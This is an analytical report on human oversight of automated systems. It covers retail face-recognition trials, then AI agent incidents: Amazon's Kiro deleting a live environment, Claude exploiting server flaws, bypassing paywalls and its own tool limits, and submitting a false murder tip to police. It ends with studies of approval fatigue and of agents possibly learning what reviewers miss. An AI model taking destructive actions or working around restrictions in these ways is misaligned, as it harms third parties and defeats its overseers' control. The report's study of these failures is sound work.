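
### How often staff approached the wrong person

Scarlatti, the analytics firm that evaluated the trial, found nine cases in which staff approached the wrong person, including two in which they asked the person to leave. Foodstuffs North Island said in *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024) that it had been right more than 98 percent of the time, based on all 1,742 alerts. That figure cannot describe the software alone, because staff did not confirm almost a third of its alerts.

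When Foodstuffs had acknowledged only five mistakes, Consumer NZ argued that the company should compare the number of mistakes with the number of people approached. This is the better measure for shoppers, since an alert that staff reject does shoppers little harm. Staff approached someone after about half the alerts, or roughly 870 times, so nine mistakes amount to about one in 97 approaches.

The real rate could be higher. Sagen's *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* quotes the estimate in the Commissioner's full report that the checking process failed in up to 13 cases. In some of these, staff approached a person without two people verifying the match. The stores' notes were unclear in another 104 cases, including 31 in which staff approached someone but did not record whether the match was correct. Sagen adds these 104 to the 13 and counts 117 potential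 failures. Unclear notes do not prove mistakes, but they make nine only a minimum. If all 31 of those approaches were also mistakes, the rate would be about one in 22.

In the best-known mistake, staff at a New World supermarket in Rotorua ordered a Māori woman to leave although she had shown identification. She took a discrimination claim to the Human Rights Review Tribunal, according to RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025). Her case shows a weakness in the process after the check, because once staff had decided she was the person on the list, even good evidence against the match did not change the outcome.

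Scarlatti attributed all nine mistakes to the human process. Staff did fail to catch them, but when a system depends on people to reject its false matches, a mistake that gets through is a failure of both the system and the people. According to Sagen's summary, the Commissioner's report said that Foodstuffs should have checked for low-quality images before the launch, and listed its failure to do so among four causes of one serious misidentification.

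### The effect on crime, and the Commissioner's conditions

Scarlatti estimated that face recognition reduced serious harmful behaviour in the trial stores by 16 percent. It attributed about half of the reduction to staff approaching repeat offenders and the rest to offenders staying away. Foodstuffs estimates that the trial prevented about 115 serious events. By early July 2026 the estimated total had reached 369, with reductions of 13 percent in serious harm, 23 percent in shoplifting and 31 percent in breaches of store bans.

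The first estimate rests on a weaker comparison than planned. Foodstuffs meant to compare the trial stores with similar stores that lacked the technology, but the comparison stores reported less and less data, so the evaluation relied more on how results changed over time. That makes it hard to separate the effect of the technology from other changes in those months, such as extra guards or a local rise in crime.

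The number of events prevented is also hard to reconcile with the company's earlier statistics. If 115 events were 16 percent of the expected total, the 25 trial stores would otherwise have had about 720. Consumer NZ noted that Foodstuffs had reported only 130 cases of assault or abuse across all 320 of its stores in the six months to March 2024. Part of the gap may be because the trial also counted disorderly conduct, or because the trial stores kept better records. The Commissioner still accepted that the technology had been effective in reducing serious violent incidents, but advised some caution about the results.

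Scarlatti thought that face recognition most likely also increased the number of shoppers staff wrongly approached, because it led staff to approach more people overall. It judged that the benefits outweighed this harm. It cited a survey in which 79 percent of adults accepted the technology in shops even if it reduced harm by less than 1 percent. The Rotorua shopper disagreed, telling reporters that nine misidentified people for about 100 prevented incidents was a high rate of harm.

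The Commissioner's approval applied only to the trial as Foodstuffs had run it. Before making the system permanent or adding stores, the company had to update its written procedures and settings to match actual practice and keep reviewing whether the technology was still justified. Webster also expected it to monitor how skin tone affected the software's accuracy and the way staff responded. Developers had not trained the software on New Zealand's population, so he could not be confident that it was free of bias against Māori and Pacific people, and he required human checks whenever it was used. Foodstuffs could not use the trial to test for this bias because it had collected no data on the ethnicity of the people misidentified.

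Foodstuffs has kept using the system. Its 2026 assessment requires two people to approve each new watchlist entry as well as each match. Staff review the lists every quarter and remove entries that have poor pictures or cause too many false alerts. Offenders stay on a list for up to two years and accomplices for three months.

### How much did human checking help?

The two systems differed in almost every respect that could affect the number of wrongful confrontations.

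| | Rite Aid | Foodstuffs North Island |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2012 to 2020 | Trial in 2024 |
| Watchlist | Tens of thousands of people, used across stores | A separate list for each store |
| Accuracy testing | None, according to the FTC | The US standards institute, NIST, tested the software |
| Human check | Staff with little or no training | Two trained members of staff |
| Outcomes of alerts | Missing for about two-thirds in the last eight months | Unclear for about 6 percent |

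Newer software and shorter lists would probably have greatly reduced false alerts even if one untrained person had checked them. Both systems also allowed for human checking, because Rite Aid's staff were free to reject a match. Workload does not seem to explain why Rite Aid's staff checked so poorly. The FTC's figures imply roughly one alert a day in each Rite Aid store in mid-2020, compared with one every three days in the New Zealand stores, and both rates leave time to look at two pictures.

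The New Zealand trial itself provides better evidence. Without a check, staff might have acted on all 1,742 alerts, including the 534 they did not confirm. If those 534 were all false and only nine other false alerts got through, the check caught about 98 percent of the software's mistakes. This is a best case because the notes have gaps, but even a much lower figure would mean that staff saved hundreds of people from being wrongly approached. Staff could do this because the task was narrow and they had both pictures in front of them, whereas Dutch tax officials received a risk score without the reasons for it.

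The trial provides less evidence about the value of the second person, because it compared stores with and without face recognition, not one checker with two. If each person wrongly accepts 10 percent of false matches and they judge independently, both would accept only 1 percent. But both look at the same blurry picture, and the second may already know what the first decided, so they will often make the same mistakes. Asking each person to decide before hearing the other's answer would make the second check more useful with almost no extra work.

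### When the alert is right and the customer is wrong

Even after a match has been checked, staff can approach the wrong person. In February 2026, *Sainsbury's shopper wrongly kicked out of store after 'Orwellian' facial recognition software* (Donaldson, 2026) reported that the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's had apologised to Warren Rajah, a data professional whom staff had ordered out of a London store. Facewatch, which supplies the software, confirmed that it had no alerts or records for Rajah (Digital Watch, *Sainsbury’s ejects shopper after facial recognition misidentification*). Sainsbury's maintained that the software had given the right signal and that staff had made the mistake (Asian Trader, *Debate heats up over facial tech as innocent shopper left humiliated*).

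In a similar incident that August, staff at another London branch stopped Matt Arnold, a comedy promoter, at a self-checkout and told him to leave, although he had scanned his shopping and loyalty card. According to Retail Customer Experience's *UK supermarket pauses facial recognition system after customer wrongly accused* (2026), Sainsbury's suspended the system at that store and said staff had mishandled a valid alert. The company already required a trained manager to review each potential match.

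Both explanations come from companies with an interest in defending the software, but a regulator could check the specific claim that there was no record for Rajah. Sainsbury's also says the system is 99.98 percent accurate, which means little unless we know what the figure measures. If it means the software wrongly flags 0.02 percent of innocent visitors, the shop in the earlier example would still get about two false alerts for every 1.8 correct ones.

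Staff mistook Rajah for someone else when they looked for the person in the alert among the customers. A second reviewer would not have prevented this if both reviewers had correctly approved the match for that other person. Staff would have had to compare the picture in the alert with Rajah before telling him to leave.

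## AI agents on live systems: Amazon's outages and Anthropic's unintended actions

Face recognition software in a shop can only raise an alert, and staff decide what to do. AI agents act on other software directly, so they can do whatever their access allows. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon reportedly deleted part of a live cloud service while trying to fix a problem. A separate run of outages hit Amazon's online shop in March 2026. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on other organisations' websites.

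The evidence is thinner than in the earlier cases. What outsiders know about Amazon's incidents comes from leaked documents, unnamed sources and the company's own statements, and Anthropic investigated its own incidents.

### The environment that Kiro deleted

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and software to other organisations. Its engineers use Kiro, an AI agent that writes and changes software, which Amazon introduced in July 2025. The Financial Times reported that in mid-December AWS engineers let Kiro change a live system, and that the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. An environment is the collection of servers and settings that a program runs on. Rebuilding one is often a sensible way to repair a test copy that nobody depends on, but customers of a live service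 have to wait until it is finished.

The interruption lasted 13 hours and affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. The Decoder reported that the region was in mainland China. Amazon said no customer had contacted it about the problem.

Amazon never published its internal report on the incident, so the newspaper relied on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. PC Gamer reports that one source said engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

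Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a role with the wrong access settings. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It called AI's involvement a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

Amazon also called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". In the statement The Decoder quotes, Amazon made the narrower claim that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", which does not rule out an internal failure that customers never saw.

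### Was it the permissions or the agent?

Amazon described the incident as a problem of access control, not AI autonomy. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the same mistake, but an AI agent made this one. The two explanations are compatible, because the agent chose an action that its permissions allowed.

Excess permissions are access rights that a person or program has but does not need for the task. Suppose an agent has to correct a wrong total in a billing report, which requires reading the report's data and changing one file. With an engineer's full access, the agent can also delete the servers, and it might do so if rebuilding them looks like the quickest repair. An engineer can hold the same rights for years without using them, because most engineers would see that deleting a live service is too drastic a way to correct a report.

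Amazon is therefore right that narrower permissions would have prevented the outage, whether a person or an agent made the change. Its claim that the agent's involvement was a coincidence is weaker. Amazon says it has seen no evidence of a difference between agents and people, but to support the claim it would have to compare how often each makes damaging changes when given the same access.

Kiro also had an approval step. An AWS spokesperson said in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action, and that users configure what it may do. If the Financial Times's source is right that nobody intervened, the engineers had either relaxed that setting or approved the deletion without questioning it. An approval step that the user can relax is a soft limit, like the warnings that Citigroup's trader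 dismissed, whereas withholding permission to delete the environment would have been a hard limit.

Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to production systems, the ones that customers use. A reviewer may now notice when someone requests more access than the job needs. But a reviewer who approves an engineer's access to a live system does not necessarily know what an agent will later do there.

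GeekWire noted that the story raised the question of who, or what, is responsible when an agent causes damage. Amazon had built the agent, employed the engineer and set the permissions, so it was responsible under either account of what happened. Responsibility would be harder to assign if one company's agent had damaged another company's systems.

### The shop outages of March 2026

The March outages affected Amazon's retail website and app and did not involve AWS. The Financial Times counted four serious incidents in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). In the worst, on 5 March, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. The tracking site Downdetector received more than 22,000 user reports, and Amazon blamed "a software code deployment", according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026).

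On 10 March Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president who runs the shop's infrastructure, used a weekly meeting to examine the outages. A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault had spread widely. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors and mentioned new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established".

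Amazon disputed much of the coverage.

| Disputed point | Press reports based on internal documents | Amazon's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | AI-assisted changes contributed to a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025 | Only one incident involved AI tools, and AI-written code caused none |
| The meeting | A special examination of the outages, which engineers had to attend | A routine weekly review |
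| Senior approval | Junior and mid-level engineers would need it for AI-assisted changes | No such requirement exists |

The disagreement about AI's role is smaller than it looks. If an engineer asks an agent for advice and then writes the code, the change is AI-assisted but contains no AI-written code. The two sides may also have counted different periods, since the note covered several months and Amazon's reply concerned the incidents discussed at the meeting. Still, one incident is not enough to establish a trend. The Financial Times saw two versions of the document and reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. The deletion may have corrected a mistake or removed an embarrassing admission, and the two versions alone don't show which.

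The dispute over senior approval remains open. According to the Financial Times, Treadwell's email presented the requirement as one of several new safeguards. The email and Amazon's denial could both be accurate if managers proposed the rule but it never took effect. CNBC reported a vaguer plan to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop. *Governing AI Agents*, a Wharton commentary, nevertheless presents the extra reviews as fact and treats them as a return to human oversight.

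### Advice from an outdated page

In the one incident that Amazon linked to AI tools, an engineer followed wrong advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The coverage does not make clear whether this caused the six-hour outage.

Limiting the agent's permissions would not have prevented this failure, because the engineer made the change. As with human review before action, the engineer could have rejected the agent's advice, but would first have had to recognise that it was wrong. Amazon did not say how much the advice was checked.

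Stale information also caused trouble in older systems. On a Monday morning in August 2015, the S&P 500 index still contained Friday's prices, so the market-wide halt did not trigger. An agent can make old information harder to recognise. An engineer who opens a wiki page might notice that nobody has edited it for three years, or that it mentions a tool the company no longer uses. If an agent turns the page into a short, confident answer, it may leave those clues out.

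Wharton recommends making agents cite up-to-date sources. This would be an easy improvement if the answer also showed each source's date, so that the engineer could judge whether it was still current. Wharton's claim that the incident is evidence that language models predict text without understanding the world is less convincing. Outdated instructions mislead people too, so the incident may reflect how Amazon maintained its wiki as much as it reflects the agent that read it.

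### What Claude did on other organisations' websites

Both Amazon episodes took place on the company's own systems, while Anthropic's disclosure of 9 October 2026 concerned systems that belonged to others. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts Claude's behaviour into four categories: running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms that it should not have submitted, reaching data behind an access restriction or a fee, and getting around limits on its own tool for reading web pages.

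Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic did not name the agencies but said it had notified each one and briefed the White House. The disclosure prompted the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

The tasks were ordinary. In one case, Claude could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, and it ended up running commands on the university's server. In another, it queried a state agency's database without paying the fee while helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The second case arose in real work, so the problem was not limited to tests.

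Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence". When Claude cannot complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping", as the company put it in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Persistence is useful when the obstacle is a broken link or a missing file, but harmful when the obstacle is there to keep people out. An agent has to tell these obstacles apart even though nobody has labelled them.

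Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and, to its knowledge, involved no customer data. It considered them much less serious than the incidents it had reported in July and September. In the incidents reported in July, Claude gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

Nobody outside Anthropic can estimate how often Claude does such things. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the October report did not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. Anthropic found most of the cases through a review of transcripts (written records of what Claude did) that began in July. It first reviewed cybersecurity tests, then other tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. It was still reviewing a much larger set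 in October, so the list of cases will probably grow.

Other companies' agents have behaved in similar ways. In September, OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. It also faces a lawsuit over claims that its agents entered the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026 a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Claude wrote that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

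Anthropic had forbidden Claude to log in anywhere, open accounts, give personal details, buy things or submit anything "destructive". The instructions did not rule out submitting forms, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Claude met no obstacle, so persistence does not explain this case. Anthropic thought that Claude had only been producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone, though it said its view of the cases might change. The police could have wasted time on the tip whatever Claude's intent.

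A list of forbidden actions gives weak protection against a system that can think of actions the list leaves out. A fixed-rule program does only what its rules specify, so forgetting to forbid something usually does no harm, but an agent may treat the omission as permission. Claude would also have had to judge whether a false tip counted as "destructive". Anthropic could have listed the permitted actions instead, or blocked all form submissions with a hard limit. Both would make an agent less useful, since many legitimate tasks end with submitting a form.

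The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. That safeguard belonged to the police, not Anthropic. The police did not explain why the tip was marked as spam, so it is unclear whether a more detailed false tip would have got through.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. The police say the company told them on 7 October, which CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) also gives as the date. Anthropic says it told them on 8 October, as soon as its technical review was complete. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Most of the delay came before Anthropic found the tip. The company had a record of what Claude had done but did not examine it in time, and the police had no reason to search their spam for a message from an AI model.

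### How this differs from older automation

The older systems could take only a few actions. MCAS could move the stabiliser, and the Robodebt software could calculate a debt. Their designers could in principle examine the worst result of each action before using the system, though Boeing did this badly. The AI agents chose for themselves to delete an environment and send a tip about a murder, without anyone having to write instructions for those actions. An organisation therefore has to estimate the worst outcome from everything the agent can access, because the task description is a poor guide.

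Agents may also keep trying when a restriction would have stopped an older program. The British flight-plan software shut down when it met a plan it could not process, and critics reasonably said that it had stopped too readily. Citigroup's trading algorithm did not look for another way to sell shares after a control suspended an order. When a restriction blocked Claude, it often looked for another way to complete its task.

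This weakens controls that depend on the agent accepting them, such as written instructions. Controls outside the agent are stronger, but Anthropic's cases show that an organisation cannot rely solely on restricting access to its own systems. Claude gained some of its access through weaknesses in other people's websites, and the police form was open to anyone. Access to the live internet is therefore a broad permission, even if the agent's owner thinks of it as a way to look things up.

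### Anthropic cuts off the internet

Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". It moved some public tests offline and stopped running others. It was also changing Claude's training and moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. The company acknowledged that training alone was not enough, at least in the short term.

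Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's new blocking software stopped every case described when the company tested it on them. This is a reasonable first test, but Anthropic already knew about those cases when it built the software, so the result doesn't show how well it would stop new ones. Boeing's new sensor monitors have the same limitation, which matters more for an agent because it can find a different way around an obstacle. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce welcomed the disclosure but said it underlined the need for outsiders to verify such systems.

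Cutting off the internet is a much stronger control, but it makes it harder to grade Claude on real-world tasks, which is why Anthropic had deliberately allowed access in some tests. Copies of websites are safer, but they cannot include every badly protected server or forgotten form that an agent will meet online. Rijo notes that businesses are giving the same kind of agents access to browsers, forms and advertising accounts. Anthropic's suspension covers only its own evaluations, so it does not affect those businesses.

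## What human oversight achieved, and what it can do for AI agents

In most of the cases so far, an organisation had either given someone the job of catching the software's mistakes or left that job to the people affected. The table shows what these people had to work with and who eventually noticed the problem. It leaves out the trading halts of August 2015, because nobody had that job, and Amazon's outages, because the public record does not show what the engineers saw.

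| Case | Who was meant to catch the error | What they could see | Time | Could they stop it? | Who caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | Trader and two monitoring teams | Hundreds of warnings and alerts | About 14 minutes of selling | The trader could | The trader, on another screen |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Pilots | Several alarms at once | Seconds | Yes, with difficulty | A third pilot on one flight; the Ethiopian crew, too late |
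| UK flight plans | Engineers | A shutdown with no obvious cause | Two to four hours | It had stopped itself | The supplier |
| Robodebt | People who got the letters | An income total, not the calculation | Four years | Only in their own case | Recipients and tribunal members, long before it ended |
| Australian cancellations | Benefits officials | Whether the person had an excuse | Two years until the pause | No | Outside lawyers |
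| Dutch childcare benefits | Tax officials | A score without reasons | Enough to request documents | Yes, case by case | The data protection regulator, years later |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | City staff | Results for each group | Three-month pilot | Yes | The city itself |
| Rite Aid | Shop staff | Two pictures, usually no score | Minutes | Yes | Staff, sometimes |
| Foodstuffs | Two trained staff | Two pictures | Minutes | Yes | Staff, in most cases |
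| Claude's police tip | Anthropic | A transcript nobody had read | 72 days | Not once Claude had sent it | The police website's filter |

People often had the power to stop a system but lacked something else they needed to oversee it. Rite Aid's staff could ignore any alert, but they had no training in comparing faces. Useful oversight seems to depend on information, time, skill, authority and a reason to disagree, and having more of one does not make up for lacking another. Dutch officials had time but only an unexplained score to go on. The 737 MAX pilots had skill, but the aircraft was certified on the assumption that they would respond in about four seconds. Australian officials had the legal authority to spare a job seeker, but the software cancelled the payment before they could act.

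People who oversee a system also need a reason to disagree with it, and this condition is the easiest to overlook. The EDPS describes an algorithm that Polish job centres used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could overrule it, but they had heavy workloads and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. Under these conditions, an adviser gains nothing by disagreeing and may get into trouble. At the New Zealand supermarkets, by contrast, the check existed to reject doubtful matches.

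### Experiments on automation bias

Experience protects people only to a limited extent against automation bias. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, and experienced radiologists were affected too.

More information can also make reviewers' decisions worse. In a 2021 experiment from the same review, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short written cases, some with a recommendation from a machine-learning model. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a brief, easily understood explanation. The Dutch officials needed reasons for their scores, but a plausible reason can also make a reviewer less careful. Information helps most when it lets the reviewer check the output against something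 independent, such as a photograph of the person.

Small amounts of extra effort also affect human oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they already had a favourable view of AI.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found a bias toward deferring to machines and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had no stake in the answers and tried to finish quickly. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own work. Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate how readily professionals defer to a machine. But an official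 with 200 cases to clear by Friday may behave more like the hurried online workers than the experts.

### When people overrule the machine and are wrong

A reviewer can also do damage by disagreeing with the system. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game about repaying money, and the researchers paid each professional according to how well a chosen applicant had done.

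One group of professionals decided without a model. Another saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one, but they did not follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the model. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The advice still affected decisions. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women, but those who used the fair model did not, and those who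 used the discriminatory model discriminated against women. The fair model did not reduce nationality bias, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences.

These experiments took place online, although the EDPS calls them field experiments, and participants earned only about €4 to €6 on average. Real recruiters have more to lose and know more about each candidate, but their motives may be no better. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

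Other research also finds that people reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw advice from an AI system and could then change their answer. When the advice contradicted them, both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. A 2018 study by Stevenson, cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), found that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk-assessment tool but later drifted back towards their old habits.

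Human review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more wrong decisions than they overturn correct ones. Let *e* be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *o* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer overturns. The error rate after review is *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *o*, which is lower than *e* only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *o*. For example, a reviewer who corrects 60 percent of errors and overturns 4 percent of correct decisions would cut a 20 percent error rate to about 11 percent, but would raise a 5 percent error rate to 5.8 percent.

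More human involvement is therefore not always better, and a reviewer who was useful last year can begin to cause more mistakes than they prevent as the software improves. But the calculation gives all errors equal weight. A reviewer who objects too often may still be worth having where a missed error could destroy a database and a needless objection wastes a minute.

### How people supervise agents in practice

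The best data on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic and concern Claude Code, its agent for writing software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, found that newer users let Claude act without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by Claude between messages from the user.)

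Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. The Decoder was more skeptical, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers. It is harder to tell whether the interruptions prevented harm, because users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17 percent of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to stay, so they may have trusted it more than the average beginner from the start.

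Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to requests after approving many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August, users were approving 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent if only 3 percent of requests deserved refusal.

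An experiment in the same article gives better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Even early in a session only about 17 percent refused, and after 50 or more requests about 5 percent did. The testers were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, and the commands were obviously dangerous. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review requests badly.

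Independent studies have found similar habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, one participant described clicking through repeated requests without looking closely, and another sometimes turned permission checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and attributed 105 partly to weak user review. In 80 of those, the user had approved everything in advance. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

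Failures that trigger no alarm are the hardest to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed its checks, and sometimes code with a defect that the checks did not reveal. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, often with high confidence. Some ran only general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it.

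Better screens improve oversight less than one might expect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how people supervise a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, 12 people supervised it on three tasks. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and person and agent together got it wrong in ten of twelve attempts. In a pizza-ordering task, one participant believed the agent's report that it had put three items in the basket when it had added only two.

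The researchers then built a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the old screen were. Groups of 12 are too small for a firm conclusion, but the clinicians who saw tidy explanations for bad advice showed a similar pattern.

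### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's point about fading skills to agents and say that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents also produce plans, messages and actions faster than anyone can read them, and the user who is supposed to inspect the work is also the customer who wants it finished.

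AI agents could add a feedback loop, because developers train models partly on what users approve. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour agents that write such reports, and those reports will weaken the next round of oversight. An agent might even learn which faults people tend not to notice.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer some objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Their answer is that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts. Another is that better explanations will solve the problem, but explanations rely on the same attention that prolonged use wears down. A third is that well-aligned agents will need no supervision. Their answer is that nobody has shown this, and that an agent trained on human preferences learns the preferences of inattentive people.

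The argument is strongest on attention and weaker on lasting loss of skill. The fall from 17 to 5 percent in Anthropic's experiment happened within a single session, so a break might reverse much of it. Much of the evidence for long-term decline comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and from people's own accounts. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential" and do not demonstrate it in a deployed agent. Experienced users also interrupt more often, which suggests that some people learn when to step in.

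Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, focus more on what companies give users to work with. (Passi is an author of both works, so their agreement is not independent support.) They argue that companies treat the presence of a person as if it were oversight. Users get pause buttons and approval requests, but they know too little about what the agent can do, and see too little of what it has done, to tell when to use them. When something goes wrong, users take the blame for a failure that others designed into the system.

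Part of the evidence is the volume of records. A system of five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, 7,230 words in all, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Another part comes from fieldwork in a biology laboratory, where scientists asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then combined them, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to average, so the answer passed the automatic test, and the scientists found the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked.

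The fruit fly case supports Passi and Singh, but it also shows human oversight succeeding. The scientists knew the correct method, had time to inspect the work and were studying agents' failures, so they had good reason to challenge it. Few offices could afford to check an agent's routine work that closely. Passi and Singh want developers to make agents' work easier to inspect, and employers to give reviewers training, time and real authority. For employers who bought agents to save labour, the training and reviewing may use up much of the saving.

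### Asking for approval less often

If people stop reading frequent permission requests, an obvious remedy is to send fewer. Under graduated autonomy, an agent does low-risk work alone and needs permission for the rest. Products already differ in when they ask, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Some ask before every action. OpenAI's Codex asks only when an action would reach outside a closed-off working area. Devin, another coding agent, asks the user to approve its plan and later the finished code. A Microsoft toolkit lets an agent ask when its confidence is low.

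The evidence supports having agents ask a person only about actions that are irreversible or costly. In a sample of about a million actions by agents built on Claude, Anthropic found that only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions would ask about irreversible ones roughly eight times, and a person can read eight requests properly. People also seem to examine larger requests more carefully. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes but only 3 percent of its requests for individual actions. They probably reject many plans because they are unsuitable, not dangerous, but the gap shows that users do read them.

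It is hard to decide which actions belong in the 0.8 percent. Claude made that classification, and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand. An action that is harmless in one place can be ruinous in another. Kiro, for example, deleted an environment that customers were using. Claude's false murder tip was also irreversible, though submitting a web form looks like a minor action. Many errors also never reach a checkpoint. The agent that picked one fly to represent the group did nothing irreversible, and its mistake would have become permanent only if a researcher had published the result.

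Another weakness of approving a plan is that the agent may not follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said. Asking for approval less often is still better than asking about everything, as long as nobody assumes that the agent is being supervised between requests.

### Samples, planted errors and automated checks

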